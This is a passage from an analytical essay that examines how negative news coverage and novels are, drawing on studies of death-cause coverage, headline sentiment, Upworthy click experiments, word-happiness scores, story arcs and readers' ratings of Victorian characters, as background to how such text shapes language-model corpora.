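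Counting acts would also help with measuring the real-world half of the ratio. Governments don't publish figures on how many people are villains, but researchers can survey people about how often others have cheated, threatened or attacked them. They would then need a representative sample of published novels, including romances and family stories, and they would have to read the full books rather than plot summaries. A summary of *Othello* will mention that Iago lies, but not how many of the other characters' conversations are honest.

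## How negative is the news, and compared with what?

Unlike novelists, reporters can't invent events, but they choose which ones to cover and how to describe them. Estimates of how negative their coverage is vary widely. One team classed 91% of the articles in part of its sample as negative, while another classed fewer than 13% of news posts that way. Much of the difference comes from what each team counted and what it compared the news with.

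### Causes of death

Our World in Data compared 15 causes of death with their news coverage in 2023 in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the website of Fox News. Coverage was similar across the three outlets, though Fox News was a little more likely to mention homicide and the New York Times to mention terrorism. The ratios below are for the New York Times.

| Cause | Share of deaths | Share of articles | Ratio |
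|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 29% | 2.8% | 0.1 |
| Cancer | 27% | 4.1% | 0.15 |
| Accidents | 7.8% | 9.7% | 1.2 |
| Homicide | under 1% | about 40% | 43 |
| Terrorism | 0.0007% | about 12% | over 18,000 |

The ratio for terrorism is so high partly because terrorism caused so few deaths. Terrorists killed 16 people in the United States in 2023, or about one in 147,000 of the 2,350,117 deaths from the 15 causes. For the ratio to be 18,000, terrorism must have appeared in about 12% of articles. With the same coverage and 32 deaths, the ratio would have been about 9,000, and with no deaths it would have been infinite.

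The 12% also includes articles about terrorism in foreign conflicts, according to Our World in Data's methodology note, and the search terms included "hostage". Hamas attacked Israel and took hostages in October 2023, so some of the 12% is presumably about people whose deaths do not appear in American statistics. The ratio for homicide is more stable, because it depends on thousands of deaths.

Even so, the figure of 43 depends heavily on which age group's deaths are used for comparison. Our World in Data used deaths at all ages. If it had used the 8% that Morin and colleagues used for Americans aged 15 to 49, the ratio for the New York Times would be about 5, close to the 5.5 for novels.

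The percentages in the table are shares of the articles that mention one of the 15 causes of death, not of everything the newspaper prints. Articles about elections, football or recipes aren't counted unless they mention one of those causes more than once. In an invented example, if a newspaper publishes 1,000 articles, of which 150 mention one of the causes and 60 mention homicide, then homicide appears in 40% of the counted articles but only 6% of all articles. The 6% is the relevant share for a language model that trains on the whole newspaper.

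The choice of newspapers seems to matter less. The overall pattern was similar when the team repeated its searches on more than 200 American news sources, although cancer and COVID-19 had somewhat larger shares and terrorism a slightly smaller one. The pattern is also old. The St. Louis Fed's *Perspectives on U.S. Media Coverage of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) cites a 1979 article by Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic, who found that newspapers overemphasised homicides, accidents and disasters and underemphasised disease. It also describes a 2008 comparison by Larisa Bomlitz and Mayer Brezis, in which the respiratory disease SARS and bioterrorism together killed fewer than a dozen Americans in 2003 but generated over 100,000 media reports, while smoking and physical inactivity killed almost 800,000 people a year and got far less attention.

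SARS also shows why a year's deaths can be a poor guide to how much coverage a disease should get. It was a new infectious disease that might have killed many people, and warnings may be one reason it didn't. The economist Guillaume Vandenbroucke, who wrote the St. Louis Fed article, argues that the best amount of coverage could depend on more than how common a disease is. Our World in Data doesn't think coverage should match deaths exactly either, and says that a newspaper constantly covering kidney failure would soon go out of business. A ratio of 43 therefore shows that the news differs from life, but it doesn't show that an editor made a mistake.

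### American headlines since 2000

Comparing news with older news avoids having to decide how much coverage a murder deserves. Rozado, Hughes and Halberstadt (2022), in *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines*, analysed 23 million headlines that 47 popular American outlets published between 2000 and 2019. They labelled each headline as positive or negative using a language model trained to recognise sentiment, then averaged the scores for each outlet and year. As a check, they had people label 1,120 of the headlines. The model's labels matched the human ones 75% of the time, not much below the 80% agreement among the people.

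Headlines became more negative over the two decades, and the change was faster after 2010. Rozado and colleagues report a 314% fall in the average score. Because the score can be above or below zero, the percentage change depends on how close to zero it started. The figure does not mean that negative headlines became four times as common.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a positive headline scores 1 and a negative one scores −1, and that the average falls from −0.05 to −0.207. That is a 314% fall, but the share of negative headlines has risen only from 52.5% to about 60%. If the average had started at −0.01, the same percentage fall would mean that the share of negative headlines rose by less than two percentage points.

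The changes in emotion are easier to interpret because they are changes in the share of headlines. A second model sorted the headlines by the main emotion they expressed. The share expressing fear rose by 150%, anger by 104%, sadness by 54% and disgust by 29%, while the share of neutral headlines fell by 30%. But the model's choice matched the human label only 39% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing, and two people agreed with each other only 36% of the time.

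Rozado and colleagues argue that mistakes about single headlines matter little when there are so many headlines. They tested this by simulating a model with the same error rates as theirs. With 100 headlines a year, it missed the trends they had built into the data, but with 10,000 it recovered them for every emotion except surprise, which they left out of their results. The argument works for random mistakes but not for mistakes that all go the same way. If the model misreads a style of headline that became popular after 2010, the mistake would look like a trend, and the simulation would not reveal it.

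The mix of outlets also changed over the period, since some, such as Breitbart, did not exist in 2000. To account for this, Rozado and colleagues repeated the analysis on 18 outlets with headlines for every year and found a similar decline. It is therefore fairly likely that American headlines became more negative, but it is less clear by how much.

A more serious limitation for the question about language models is that "negative" covers both suffering and wrongdoing. In Rozado and colleagues' examples, one headline describes the Prime Minister as a victim of defamation and another describes the Prime Minister as selfish. Both are negative, but only the second criticises the Prime Minister's character. The researchers could not tell which kind had become more common. The average headline was also only about nine words long, so headlines are a very small part of the text when a model trains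 on full articles.

Longer texts don't show the same clear decline. *Stable Sentiment and Persistent Dynamics in U.S. Economic News over 45 Years* (Rocha, 2026) used a daily index of the tone of economic news in 24 American newspapers from 1980 to 2025. The average balance of positive and negative coverage stayed broadly the same, but both good and bad spells grew longer, and bad spells tended to last longer than good ones. The index covers only economic news, so this doesn't refute the finding about headlines in general.

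*Characterizing Linguistic Shifts in Croatian News via Diachronic Word Embeddings* (2025) covers both headlines and full articles. Positive articles became more common as neutral ones became less common, and negativity increased only slightly, mostly in the headlines. An analysis of headlines alone would have exaggerated how negative Croatian news was becoming.

### One pandemic in different countries

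During a pandemic, journalists in different countries cover much the same event, so researchers can compare their coverage. Sacerdote, Sehgal and Cook (2020), in *Why Is All COVID-19 News Bad News?*, analysed about 20,000 English-language articles and television transcripts from January to July 2020. All were about vaccines, rising or falling case numbers, or the reopening of schools and businesses. In major American outlets, such as CNN, Fox News and the New York Times, 91% of the stories were negative, compared with 54% in major outlets elsewhere.

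Sacerdote and colleagues classified the articles by starting with 200 that human readers had judged strongly positive or strongly negative. A program learned which short phrases distinguished the two groups, then estimated how likely every other article was to be negative. "Clinical trial" was strong evidence that an article was positive, while "death toll" and "White House" were strong evidence that it was negative. Treating "White House" as a negative phrase could exaggerate the difference between countries, because American outlets mention the White House more often than foreign ones do, whatever the tone of the article.

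Sacerdote and colleagues also counted words from a standard list of negative ones, a method that doesn't have this problem. About 4% of the words in an average article were on the list. After adjusting for article length and week of publication, they found that major American outlets used more of these words than major foreign ones, by 0.23 standard deviations, or about five extra words in every 1,000. By the first method, with the same adjustments, an article from the American outlets was 25 percentage points more likely to be negative. A reader would probably notice that difference but might well miss five extra negative words in 1,000.

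The two methods give opposite results for scientific journals. Sacerdote and colleagues report that the first method classed 65% of journal articles on COVID-19 as negative, a higher share than in the foreign press. But the journals' articles on vaccines were one standard deviation below average in their use of negative words.

Smaller and local American outlets were about as likely to publish a negative article as major foreign ones, and they used fewer negative words, so the high American figure doesn't apply to American journalism as a whole. The main figures changed little as the researchers revised their work. The St. Louis Fed reports 90% and 54% from a later version with about 43,000 stories from all of 2020, and the researchers gave 87% and 50% in The Hill's *Is there any good news in the fight against COVID-19?*

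Sacerdote and colleagues also found that the tone of the coverage did not follow the number of new cases in the United States. From 24 April to 27 June, when they describe American cases as falling, major American outlets ran 5.3 stories mentioning increases for every one mentioning decreases. But by the researchers' own account, cases began to rise again around 15 June, so the last part of that period doesn't belong in the comparison.

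Their counts for major foreign outlets over the same weeks give a ratio of nearly 13 to 1, higher than for the American press, but cases worldwide were rising at the time, so those outlets had more increases to report. Nicholson's master's thesis, a longer study of more than 900,000 articles from the United States, Canada and Britain, also found that coverage was far more negative than positive even when cases and hospital admissions were falling.

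News coverage of an epidemic can stay negative after cases peak without distorting anything, because people are still dying. *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026) describes this pattern in news of a measles outbreak in Bangladesh. The share of negative headlines rose from 56% in March to 80% in May, when cases peaked, and then to 88% from June onwards, as cases fell but the total number of deaths kept rising. The first and last percentages are rough because each comes from only 32 headlines.

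### One Facebook post in eight

The strongest evidence that the news is not mostly negative comes from *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak, 2025), which analysed 6.1 million Facebook posts that 97 news organisations in six countries published between January 2020 and April 2024. A language model trained on examples labelled by people classified 14.8% of the posts as negative. To keep the busiest outlets from dominating the result, the study also estimated the share for a typical post by a typical outlet on a typical day, which was 12.6%, with an uncertainty range of 10.9% to 14.6%.

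Talaga and colleagues found that political posts were no more negative than posts about sport, celebrities or the weather. The United States had the lowest share of negative posts (10.7%), followed by Britain (14.5%), Ireland (17.0%), Poland (17.4%), Spain (18.6%) and France (19.7%). Negative posts drew somewhat fewer reactions and comments than other posts.

The choice of subject may partly explain the gap between 12.6% and 91%. Talaga and colleagues included everything the outlets posted, even cartoons and advertisements for online events, while Sacerdote and colleagues looked only at news about a deadly disease. The treatment of neutral items also matters. In the Facebook study, a neutral report of new COVID-19 cases did not count as negative. In the pandemic study, the program was trained only on strongly positive and strongly negative articles, so it had no neutral category.

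Facebook posts are also shorter than articles, and editors select which stories to post. To see how much the length mattered, Talaga and colleagues compared the labels for 212 posts with the labels for the full articles. The labels matched in 77.9% of cases, close to the 82% expected if the model's own mistakes caused all the disagreements. This suggests that length made little difference, but it doesn't test the effect of selection. They cite research suggesting that editors prefer emotional stories for Facebook, in which case the outlets' websites may be even less negative than their posts.

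The finding doesn't contradict the one about causes of death or the trend in headlines. A newspaper can devote 40% of its articles about causes of death to homicide and still publish mostly neutral or cheerful articles, as long as most of them are about something else. The share of negative headlines can also grow for twenty years and still be small, and that series ends in 2019, while the posts begin in 2020.

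The ranking of countries is harder to reconcile. Major American outlets were the most negative about COVID-19, but American outlets were the least negative on Facebook. Their pandemic coverage may have been unusual, which would explain part of the difference. In a sample of pre-2020 articles on other subjects, Sacerdote and colleagues found major American outlets only modestly more negative than the rest, though this still conflicts with the Facebook result. The remaining difference could be due to which outlets each team chose or what American editors post on Facebook, but neither study can settle this.

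### Bad events and bad tellings

In *BAIT*, Fettach and De Bie (2026) ask people who label news articles to distinguish a bad event from a negative account of it. Their instructions include two versions of an invented report in which an economy loses 200,000 jobs and gains 30,000. One version calls the losses a "catastrophic collapse" and the gains "modest". The other gives both numbers and the net loss of 170,000. The event is equally bad in both, but only the first counts as negatively biased, because it gives the losses more weight than the facts support.

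By this standard, 23 of 50 articles contained at least one such passage. The articles came from a collection on subjects such as migration, climate change and the war in Ukraine, so they are not typical of news in general. People also found the distinction hard to apply. One reader marked 24 articles and another marked only 11, before a third person settled the disagreements. When Fettach and De Bie gave the same task to six recent language models, the models marked 39 articles on average, often because a passage contained alarming words rather than slant. Anyone who uses a model to measure how negatively journalists write may therefore partly be measuring how bad the events were.

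The larger studies mostly don't distinguish negative events from negative language. Our World in Data counted subjects, so a calm report of a murder affected its ratio as much as a lurid one. Talaga and colleagues deliberately combined negative events and negative language, because they thought that people could not reliably separate them. Their 12.6% therefore includes neutrally worded reports of violent crimes.

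The 12.6% figure also leaves out a good deal of conflict. Talaga and colleagues told their labellers not to count most follow-up stories about crimes, such as a report that a woman who stabbed her boyfriend had avoided jail. They also excluded fighting between armies, unless the report mentioned harm to civilians or unusual cruelty, and posts that insulted one person while praising another. All of these involve people attacking each other, which is what matters for the argument about language models, so the share of posts with some conflict could be well above 12.6%.

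The measles headlines are the opposite case, very negative but with little hostility. Of the 32 headlines from June onwards, 84% stressed the risk and only one (3%) blamed anybody. The share that blamed someone never exceeded 12% in any month of the outbreak. Such headlines would give a model many examples of danger but very few of people harming each other.

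## Why do editors and readers select bad news?

Reporters have new cases to write about every day during a measles outbreak, but much less to write about in the years when vaccination prevents one. The amount of bad news therefore depends partly on how often good and bad developments produce something new to report, and partly on what editors choose and what readers want.

### Fast bad news and slow good news

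In *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965), Johan Galtung and Mari Ruge examined how Norwegian newspapers covered crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. They listed 12 features that make an event more likely to become news, which researchers now call news values. Negativity is one of them, but Galtung and Ruge thought that bad events also tended to have other features on the list. An event fits a daily paper best if it happens between one issue and the next, as a fatal accident does, while bringing up a child takes many years. They also thought bad events were less expected and that people agreed more readily about what they meant.

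Slow improvement is a poor fit for a daily paper. Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people one year and 97,000 the next. That is about eight fewer deaths a day, but reporters can't interview the people who were spared, because nobody knows who they are. A bus crash that kills eight people will produce several articles by the evening, while the annual disease figures might produce one.

Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill revised the list for British newspapers in 2001 and 2017. Both versions include good and bad news, but their examples of good news, such as rescues and cures, tend to be sudden too. In 2017 they made conflict a news value of its own, separate from bad news. A story can involve just one of the two, such as a drought (bad news) or a leadership contest (conflict).

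News also tends to leave out how problems are solved. Shoemaker writes in *News and Newsworthiness* that the bad news comes first, and later developments are more likely to become news if they are bad too. Eventually someone solves the problem, but "Problem resolution is good news, which most of the time means no news". Shoemaker adds that people enjoy seeing good triumph over evil, but not too often, because it is always the same story.

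If this is right, news may give a language model a different script from the one in fairy tales. The girl in "The Swan-Geese" gets her brother back, but a series of news reports may stop before anyone has put things right. A model trained only on such reports would learn from more accounts of how crises begin than of how they end.

### Bad news or surprising news?

Lists of news values come from what newspapers printed, so they can't show what editors rejected. Economic statistics avoid this problem, because governments publish the good figures along with the bad ones. *The Gatekeeping Function* (Soroka, 2012) uses them to compare the distribution of real changes with the distribution of coverage. The "gatekeeping function" is whatever turns the first distribution into the second. Soroka examined unemployment first, then inflation and interest rates.

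Suppose unemployment rises sharply in 20 months out of 100, falls sharply in 20 and hardly moves in 60. Suppose also that 40% of the coverage is about the sharp rises, 20% is about the sharp falls and 40% is about the months with little change. The overrepresentation ratio, which is the share of coverage divided by the share of months, is then 2 for sharp rises, 1 for sharp falls and about 0.7 for months with little change.

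Newspapers seem to respond more to bad economic news than to good. *Negativity and Positivity Biases in Economic News Coverage*, by Soroka and several colleagues, followed American newspapers and Twitter from 2008 to 2014. The tone of the newspapers reacted more strongly when unemployment got worse, while the tone of Twitter reacted more strongly when it improved. Since both were responding to the same economy, the difference is hard to explain by events alone.

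A preference for bad news can be difficult to distinguish from a preference for surprising news. Lamberson and Soroka (2024), in *A Model of Attentiveness to Outlying News*, suggest that bad news gets attention partly because it lies further from what people expect. If so, the preference for bad news should change as expectations change. After a long run of disasters, a quiet week might be more surprising than another disaster, but an editor with a fixed preference for bad news would still print the disaster.

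In the *Supplemental Appendix for What is Newsworthy?*, Armona, Gentzkow and colleagues turn this idea into a test. They imagine a news outlet that only wants to help its audience. Each person has to make a decision without knowing some fact, such as tomorrow's weather. The outlet knows the fact and should report it if letting people act on their old expectation would do at least as much harm as taking the airtime from something else. Reporting every sunny day in Los Angeles would waste airtime, because people there already expect sun.

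To measure surprise, Armona and colleagues use a score from weather forecasting. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the score is the square of the difference between the probability people gave it and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If people think an event has a 10% chance and it happens, the score is 0.9 squared, or 0.81. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. The score doesn't depend on whether the event is good or bad, so an unexpected cure scores as highly as an equally unexpected epidemic.

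They then looked at the evening news on ABC, CBS and NBC from 1968 to 2013. Once they allowed for surprise, most or all of the broadcasts' strong apparent bias towards bad news about unemployment disappeared. The same happened with an apparent preference for reporting American military casualties in Iraq over those in Afghanistan.

This is good evidence that counting bad stories exaggerates editors' taste for them, though editors may still prefer bad news to some extent. Armona and colleagues measured whether the broadcasts covered unemployment and for how long, so their measure would miss a broadcaster that gave good and bad figures equal time but described the bad ones more gloomily. An editor who chose surprising news only to attract viewers would also produce coverage much like that of the helpful outlet in the model. Soroka and Wlezien (2026), in *Negativity and Misinformation*, still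 hold that negativity bias accounts for a substantial part of the inaccuracy in news coverage, and they too use television reports on unemployment as their example.

### What people buy and what they click

Sales figures suggest that editors have a commercial reason to prefer bad news. For *Negativity in Democratic Politics* (2014), Soroka compared the covers of the Canadian magazine *Maclean's* with two decades of weekly newsstand sales. Negative covers sold better, even after allowing for the season and the cover's subject. *Why do we pay more attention to negative news* (Soroka, 2015) gives the difference as roughly 30%. Soroka also mentions a Russian news site that lost 66% of its readers on a day when it printed only good news. One day at one site is weak evidence, since the stories may also have been dull.

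People may not know that they prefer bad news. *Consumer Demand for Cynical and Negative News Frames*, by Marc Trussler and Soroka, describes a laboratory experiment in which people chose news stories. Participants mostly picked negative stories, even when they said they would like more positive ones.

The largest experiments come from Upworthy, an American website famous for its clickbait. Its editors commonly had to write 25 headlines for a story, and the site tested the most promising ones. It showed each homepage visitor one version at random and recorded how many people saw each version and how many clicked on it. Random assignment meant that a headline could not do better merely by reaching keener readers.

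For *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) obtained 22,743 of these experiments, from January 2013 to April 2015. They kept the 12,448 that compared different headlines, which contained about 53,700 headlines. Visitors had seen these headlines more than 205 million times and clicked on them almost 2.8 million times. The researchers counted the positive and negative words in each headline using a standard word list, then compared headlines for the same story.

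For a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes. The average click rate was 1.39%, so if 100,000 people saw a typical headline, one more negative word would add about 32 clicks to the usual 1,390.

The word list is a crude measure of tone. In one experiment, the most popular headline invited people who understood the numbers 4 and 20 (a cannabis reference) to "Hear This Shit". The list counts "shit" as negative, though the headline is plainly meant to be fun. Robertson and colleagues got similar results with two other word lists, but any word list will tend to misclassify friendly swearing.

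Words associated with sadness increased clicks, words associated with joy or fear reduced them, and words associated with anger had no clear effect. Robertson and colleagues had predicted that fear and anger would both increase clicks. In an analysis they had not planned, combinations of emotions such as outrage did attract more clicks, but the main results don't suggest that Upworthy's readers were especially keen on threats.

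Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023) analysed the same archive differently in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*. They compared 24,333 pairs of headlines, each pair for the same story with the same picture, to find which features the winners tended to have. Like Robertson and colleagues, they had registered their hypotheses after seeing only a small part of the data, so they could not adjust them to fit the rest.

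Negative words also helped headlines in the study by Gligorić and colleagues. Their estimate implies that if two headlines differed only in that one had a negative word, that one would win about 54 or 55 times in 100. Words such as "I" and "she" helped slightly more. Positive words had no statistically significant effect, though the estimate was in the same direction as in the study by Robertson and colleagues. The results may differ because Gligorić and colleagues recorded only which headline won, while Robertson and colleagues also used how much it won by.

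All the features together, including length and pronouns, predicted the winning headline only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Visitors saw a random headline, but the editors did not add negative words at random, so a headline with one could differ from its rivals in other ways. Gligorić and colleagues adjusted for the features they had measured, which would not include how funny a headline was.

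The archive also had a fault. Matias (2024), who helped publish the archive, reports that 22% of the experiments may not have assigned headlines properly. The likely cause was a system that stored copies of the homepage to cope with heavy traffic. It may have shown everybody the same headline for a while and then switched to the next, so the time of day could have affected the results. Both teams repeated their analyses without the suspect experiments, and their findings hardly changed.

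### How the body reacts

Soroka and Stephen McAdams recorded viewers' heart rate and sweating during real television news to measure reactions that clicks can't show. Sweating indicates arousal, and a slower heart rate indicates attention. In the 2015 article, Soroka reports that negative stories increased both, while positive stories had little more effect than the grey screen between stories.

For *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news* (2019), Soroka, Patrick Fournier and Lilach Nir ran a similar experiment with more than 1,000 people in 17 countries on six continents. On average, people again reacted more strongly to the negative stories. But individuals varied considerably, and the researchers advised news producers not to underestimate the audience for positive news. Even if people react more strongly to bad news on average, a sizeable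 minority may react more strongly to good news, and an outlet could support itself by serving them.

These experiments measure how viewers react to news stories that someone else has chosen for them. A person may sweat at a report of a bombing and then decide to watch less news. The usual evolutionary explanation for this reaction is that missing a danger harmed our ancestors more than missing an opportunity did. Soroka admits that this is hard to prove, and an experiment on living viewers can show only that the reaction exists.

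### Sharing and commenting

Studies of social media seem to contradict each other. In *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024), Watson, van der Linden and colleagues counted the Facebook and Twitter posts that linked to each of 95,282 articles from the Daily Mail, the Guardian, the New York Times and the New York Post. Negative articles got 1.91 times as many posts as comparable articles that were not negative. The increase was 98% on Facebook and 34% on Twitter.

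By contrast, Talaga and colleagues found in a six-country study that negative posts on news organisations' own Facebook pages got fewer comments and fewer reactions such as likes. The table compares both sets of results with the clicks on Upworthy.

| What people did | Who else could see it | What the researchers compared | Result for negative items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked on a headline | Nobody | Headlines for the same story | 2.3% more clicks per negative word |
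| Posted a link to an article | Friends or followers | Different articles from four newspapers | 91% more posts |
| Reacted to an outlet's Facebook post | Other users | Different posts from 97 outlets | About 15% fewer reactions |
| Commented on an outlet's post | Other users | The same posts | About 13% fewer comments |
| Shared an outlet's post | Friends or followers | The same posts | No significant difference |

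Robertson and colleagues point out that people click in private but share in public, where they care what others think of them. This may explain why fear and anger seem to matter more for sharing than for clicking. But it can't explain the main contradiction, because the results for posting links and writing comments are opposite even though both are public.

The reaction buttons might explain some of it, because people may hesitate to press "like" under a report of a death even if they read all of it. But comments fell by nearly as much as reactions, and a comment doesn't have to express approval. The drop was also concentrated in politics. For other subjects, Talaga and colleagues found no reliable link between negativity and any of the three responses.

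The studies also differ in who chose the items. In Watson and colleagues' study, users picked articles and shared them on Facebook or Twitter. In the six-country study, editors chose what to post and users responded. Neither team divided its counts by the number of people who had seen each item, as the Upworthy researchers could. So negative articles might get more links because newspapers display them more prominently, and negative posts might get fewer comments because Facebook shows them to fewer people.

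The choice of outlets probably also matters. Talaga and colleagues found that negativity increased engagement for some outlets and reduced it for others, so a study of four newspapers could easily produce an untypical result. Watson and colleagues found a larger effect on Facebook for the two right-leaning papers (122% more posts) than for the two left-leaning ones (70%). The gain for negative political articles was also larger when they were about the side the newspaper opposed, which suggests that some of the sharing comes from hostility towards opponents.

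Stanford HAI's *The Data Behind Your Doom Scroll* (2024) describes a study of nearly 30 million Twitter posts by more than 180 news organisations. Like the six-country study, it looked at the outlets' own posts, but it found that negative and highly emotional ones were the most likely to go viral. The psychologist Brian Knutson, who led the study, thinks balanced outlets have become more negative by following biased ones in pursuit of engagement. That is a plausible account of how readers influence editors, but a count of posts can't show why editors changed their behaviour.

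### Events, editors and readers

Events probably account for much of the tilt towards bad news, because harm is often sudden and improvement often slow. The unemployment broadcasts support this, since most of their apparent bias disappeared once Armona and colleagues allowed for surprise. Surprise may also explain much of the attention to murder, though nobody has applied their test to causes of death.

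Editors also contribute to the selection of bad news. Newspapers and Twitter users reacted differently to the same unemployment figures, and major American outlets covered COVID-19 far more negatively than major outlets elsewhere. The difference in COVID-19 coverage could partly reflect what editors believed their readers wanted, though.

Readers' part in the selection is the hardest to measure. The Upworthy experiments suggest that readers slightly prefer negative wording. In about 31% of the headline pairs that Gligorić and colleagues studied, only one headline had a negative word. If editors always ran the headline that won the test, the share of published headlines with a negative word would rise by about 1.4 percentage points. Editors who learned from each test and wrote more negative headlines for the next one could raise it more over time.

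That calculation applies only to wording, because the competing headlines were all for the same story. It doesn't measure how much more readers want a story about a murder than one about pensions. The *Maclean's* sales figures bear more directly on that question and show a much larger effect, but people were not randomly assigned to see different covers. To separate the three influences properly, researchers would need a newsroom's records of the stories its reporters proposed, the ones its editors ran, and how many people read each one.

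Readers affect a language model's corpus mainly by influencing what editors publish. A story that a million people click on adds no more text than one nobody reads, unless other outlets copy it or people write about it.

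## Does text full of conflict have a hostile tone or moral?

A newspaper can report many murders and still contain more pleasant words than unpleasant ones, and a novel can feature a villain throughout but lead readers to side with the victims. If newspapers and novels are usually like this, a corpus full of conflict need not be hostile in tone or moral, and the argument about language models is somewhat weaker.

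### Pleasant words

In 1969 two psychologists proposed the Pollyanna hypothesis, that people everywhere use positive words more than negative ones. *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (Dodds, Clark and colleagues, 2014) tested it on 24 corpora in 10 languages. The corpora included tweets, books, song lyrics, film subtitles and the New York Times. Paid native speakers rated between 5,000 and 10,000 of the most common words in each corpus by how each word made them feel, from 1 (saddest) to 9 (happiest), with 5 as neutral. Each word received 50 ratings, for about five million in all.

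In every corpus, more than half of the words scored above 5. The New York Times had the seventh-highest median of the 24, ahead of English-language Twitter. The Arabic, Indonesian, Korean and Russian film subtitles ranked between 11th and 23rd. Common words were about as positive as rarer ones. But people rated each word out of context, and Dodds and colleagues say the result doesn't mean that every text is positive.

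The team's books came from Google Books, which mixes novels with other kinds of writing. The New York Times' *According to the Words, the News Is Actually Good* reports that the team also scored more than 10,000 novels and found their overall tone positive. Among the newspaper's own sections, Society scored highest, at 6.98, because of words such as "bride". Science scored lower, at 5.71, because of words such as "cancer". International news, which includes coverage of foreign wars, scored lowest, at 5.21, but was still slightly above neutral.

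Dodds, Alshaabi and colleagues later argued in *Ousiometrics* (2021) that the preference is really for safe words over dangerous ones. On their scale, "serenity" is very safe and "murderer" very dangerous. This time they weighted each word by how often it occurred, and found a bias towards safe words in English fiction, Jane Austen's work, the New York Times and the Sherlock Holmes stories.

The Holmes result is a reason to be careful with the other results. Most of the Holmes stories are about crimes, so if their words are mostly safe, safe words are poor evidence of safe events. Part of the explanation may be that the word "be" counts as fairly safe, even in a sentence like "He will be dead by morning". It scores −0.3 on a scale where the safest words are near −0.6, and it is so common that it forms the highest peak in the results for Austen, the New York Times and Twitter.

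### Scoring a theft and a cure

Researchers score a whole text for happiness by averaging the ratings of its words, counting each word every time it occurs. If *h* is a word's rating and *f* its frequency, the score is Σ*fh* / Σ*f*. When Dodds and colleagues scored novels, they left out words with ratings between 3 and 7, because words close to neutral, such as "the" (4.98), weaken the signal.

The table applies this method to two invented sentences, with invented ratings.

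| Sentence | Words that count | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A smiling friend swore his love and stole her pension. | smiling 8, friend 8, love 8, stole 2 | 26 ÷ 4 = 6.5 |
| The doctor cured a deadly disease, and no patient died. | cured 8, deadly 2, disease 2, died 2 | 14 ÷ 4 = 3.5 |

The method scores the theft as happy and the cure as sad because it doesn't account for who did what to whom, and it discards the "no" that shows the patients survived.

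The method isn't meant for single sentences, though. Reagan, Mitchell and colleagues (2016) warn in *The emotional arcs of stories are dominated by six basic shapes* that word lists usually do worse than random guessing on them, so they score 10,000 words at a time, which lets errors in opposite directions cancel out.

Some mistakes in judging tone by counting pleasant and hostile words won't cancel out, because they all go in the same direction. Iago tells Othello "My lord, you know I love you" while he is ruining him, and the other characters keep calling Iago honest, so his treachery adds pleasant words throughout the play. Word counts are therefore least reliable for friendly deception, the kind of conduct that worries people most in an AI assistant.

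### Falls and recoveries

Researchers can also follow the tone of a novel as it changes. They score the first 10,000 words, move the window along a little, score again, and draw a curve through the results. Reagan and colleagues did this for 1,327 books, mostly fiction, from the free online library Project Gutenberg. They found six common shapes:

- a rise ("rags to riches")
- a fall ("tragedy")
- a fall and then a rise ("man in a hole")
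- a rise and then a fall ("Icarus")
- a rise, a fall and a rise ("Cinderella")
- a fall, a rise and a fall ("Oedipus")

Trouble followed by recovery is therefore a familiar pattern, but half of the shapes end with a fall. Reagan and colleagues measured each curve against the book's own average, so a curve can fall without the tone dropping below neutral.

According to The New York Times, *The Count of Monte Cristo* dips below neutral when the hero is in prison, and *Harry Potter and the Half-Blood Prince* does so when Dumbledore dies, but both then recover. *Moby-Dick* ends low, and Dodds and colleagues found that words such as "shot", "die" and "evil" were more frequent in its last tenth than in its first quarter. They had to leave out "cry", which in Melville usually means "shout", and "Coffin", which is a Nantucket surname.

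They also make the debatable claim that their curve for *Crime and Punishment* correctly shows a low ending. On the last pages, the murderer, Raskolnikov, begins to love Sonya and hope for a new life, but a 10,000-word window mixes those pages with his trial and his time in a prison camp.

A story with a rising emotional arc isn't necessarily gentle either. The hero of *The Count of Monte Cristo* escapes from prison, finds a fortune and spends most of the book taking revenge on the men who had him imprisoned. Reagan and colleagues stress that a story's emotional arc doesn't show its plot or intended meaning.

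### The books that lasted

The Victorian novels that people still read are less positive in their wording than the ones that sold best at the time. In *Weak Negative Correlation between the Present Day Popularity and the Mean Emotional Valence*, Veleski scored 846 novels published in Britain between 1891 and 1901. Each word had a value from −1 to 1, a sentence's score was the sum of its words' values, and a novel's score was the average over its sentences. The average for all the novels was 0.15. Canonical novels, meaning those that Penguin, Oxford or Broadview had recently published, averaged 0.087, and the bestsellers of the day were significantly more positive than the canonical novels.

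The average for the canonical novels is still above zero, so "darker" here means less positive. The difference may come from genre, since many of the canonical novels are Gothic or science fiction. Veleski found only a weak link between a novel's tone and its popularity today, and had full texts for 846 of the 6,358 novels from that decade. Most of the forgotten novels were missing.

*Dracula* scored 0.103, more positive in tone than the average canonical novel, even though Lucy becomes a vampire and her friends have to drive a stake through her heart. Veleski attributes the score partly to the affectionate letters that Lucy and Mina exchange earlier in the book.

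### Whose side the novels take

Tone is a poor guide to what a novel endorses, so some researchers have asked readers about the characters. Carroll, Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Graphing Jane Austen*, surveyed 519 scholars and students of nineteenth-century British fiction. Each picked a character from a list and said whether it was a protagonist, an antagonist or an associate of either. They also rated the character's motives and personality, and their own feelings about the character. The survey produced 1,470 completed questionnaires on 435 characters from 144 novels by writers from Austen to E. M. Forster.

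In the table, 0 is the average for all the characters and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

| What readers rated | Male protagonists | Female protagonists | Male antagonists | Female antagonists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit of wealth, power and prestige | −0.03 | −0.26 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Constructive effort (learning, creating, making friends, helping others) | 0.59 | 0.41 | −0.64 | −0.50 |
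| Agreeableness | 0.25 | 0.52 | −1.13 | −1.19 |
| Reader's dislike | −0.37 | −0.47 | 1.38 | 1.21 |
| Reader's interest | −0.15 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

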